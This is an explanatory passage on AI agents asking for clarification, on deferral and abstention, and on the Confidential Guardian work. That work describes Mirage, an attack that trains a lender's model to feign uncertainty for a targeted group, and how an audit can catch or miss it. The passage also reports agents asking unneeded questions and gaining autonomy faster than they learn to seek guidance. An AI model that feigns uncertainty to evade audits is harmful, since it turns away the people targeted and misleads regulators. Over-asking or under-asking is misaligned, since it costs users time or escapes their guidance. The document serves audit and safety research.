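Coding agents usually have one user each, so they don't create a shared queue, but they can still ask too often or too rarely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 sessions with Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software vendor Cosmic, it asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

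The increase suggests that Claude Code responds to difficulty, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may ask questions that are unnecessary or badly timed. When Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to seek approval before an action in 11%. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories.

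Independent data gives a much lower rate. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, regardless of how much of the code it wrote. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back on its work in 45.7%, for instance by correcting it or reporting a failure.

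These developers may differ from Anthropic's wider user base, and an average over all turns will be lower than a figure for the hardest tasks. Baumann and colleagues conclude that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance. The pushback is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because asking beforehand could have prevented a misunderstanding about what the user wanted, but not a bug that neither side had foreseen.

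#### What the developers' guidelines ask for

Published guidelines ask models to weigh the value of a question against the interruption it causes. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells the assistant to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that a model acting as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

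In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to strongly prefer conventional, expected behaviour. If Claude sees reason to depart from what the people it works for want, it should choose a cautious option, such as raising a concern or declining to continue. On long tasks, it should look for ways to avoid losing time to waiting, such as making its choices easy to reverse and continuing to work. It should be most willing to pause just before a destructive action.

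Asking a person only before irreversible actions fits the cost rule well, since a question is most useful when a mistake can't be undone. It would also keep the number of questions down. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. A model still has to recognise these actions, and it is most likely to get this wrong in an unfamiliar setting.

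#### Passing on the reason as well as the case

Whoever receives a deferred case can do more with it if they know why it was deferred. Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, applied this to an assistant for online merchants at Shopify, in which a coordinating model passes requests to smaller specialised models. They trained the smaller models to return one of four reasons when they could not handle a request:

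- the request is ambiguous
- it lacks necessary information
- the model doesn't have the required function
- the request belongs with another model

The coordinator can then ask the merchant a question or send the request elsewhere. The smaller models' share of correct responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. A program checked the form of the responses, and a language model checked their content. Abstaining was the right response to only 12% of the 4,000 test requests, so some of the gain probably came from better answers to the other requests.

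### When abstention makes one group worse off

Raising a confidence threshold can make a system less accurate for some people even while its overall accuracy improves. In 2021, Erik Jones and colleagues found on several image and text datasets that abstaining on low-confidence inputs often widened the accuracy gap between groups. For some groups, accuracy fell on the inputs the system still answered.

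Deferring low-confidence cases to a person can lower a model's accuracy on the cases it still answers, if the model relies on a feature that is unreliable for one group. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise camels partly by the sand around them, and gets 60 out of 100 camels in meadows right. It is most confident when grass fills the picture, and it is usually wrong about those pictures. With a strict confidence threshold, it answers 40 of the 100 and gets 16 right, so its accuracy on meadow camels drops from 60% to 40%. Within this group, confidence has an inversion zone of the kind Doku describes. A check on all pictures together could miss it, because most camels in the collection stand on sand.

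Deferring to a person can correct a model's errors if the person is better on the cases they receive, or add to them if the person is biased. Madras and colleagues found in simulations that a model could make the joint decisions fairer if its training included the person's biased decisions. Designers need separate records for each group to find out whether deferral is correcting errors or adding to them.

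### Pretended uncertainty

An organisation could also feign uncertainty to turn people away. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows how this attack works, and how the calibration audit meant to expose it works. In the paper's example, a lender labels certain applicants "uncertain" and sends them into a review so burdensome that many give up, so regulators see fewer outright rejections.

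Their attack, Mirage, trains the model normally except on a chosen group. For that group, it trains the model towards probabilities that only slightly favour the correct label. With C labels, the targets are

ε + (1 − ε) / C for the correct label, and (1 − ε) / C for each of the others

With two labels and ε = 0.2, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The model still picks the right label, but any system that requires 90% confidence will abstain.

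The researchers tried this attack on a loan dataset. They targeted applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the data. Accuracy in this group was 93.6% before the attack and 93.7% after it, so an audit that checked only accuracy would have missed it.

The attack leaves the model badly calibrated for these applicants, with a target confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 94%. The audit looks for such gaps without making the lender reveal its model:

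1. The auditor supplies a set of reference cases with known answers.
2. The lender commits cryptographically to one model, so that it can't swap in another during the audit.
3. For each case, the lender gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the hidden model really produced the stated confidence and reveals nothing else about it.
4. The protocol calculates the calibration gap in each band of confidence.
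5. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below an agreed limit.

On the loan data, the gap in the targeted confidence band was 11 percentage points, much less than the gap for the targeted applicants alone, presumably because the band also contained applicants the model was genuinely unsure about. The limit must therefore be strict enough to catch a small targeted group among genuinely uncertain cases, but not so strict that a model fails the audit for ordinary miscalibration. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a failed audit is a reason to investigate and does not prove intent.

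The audit also needs reference cases from the targeted group. The attack became harder to detect as the researchers removed more of these cases from the reference set. An auditor who doesn't know which group might be targeted therefore needs reference cases from many groups, and checking them on a large model takes a lot of time and data transfer. Each loan record took 0.42 seconds to check, but each face photograph took an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication. At that rate, 1,000 photographs would take almost four days.

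A lender could pass the audit and still treat a group unfairly. It could leave the model unchanged and refuse the group's applicants under a separate rule, which the auditor would find only by comparing actual refusals with the model's confidence. It could also collect very little data about the group. The model's uncertainty would then be genuine and its confidence could be well calibrated, but the lender could have reduced that uncertainty by collecting more data.
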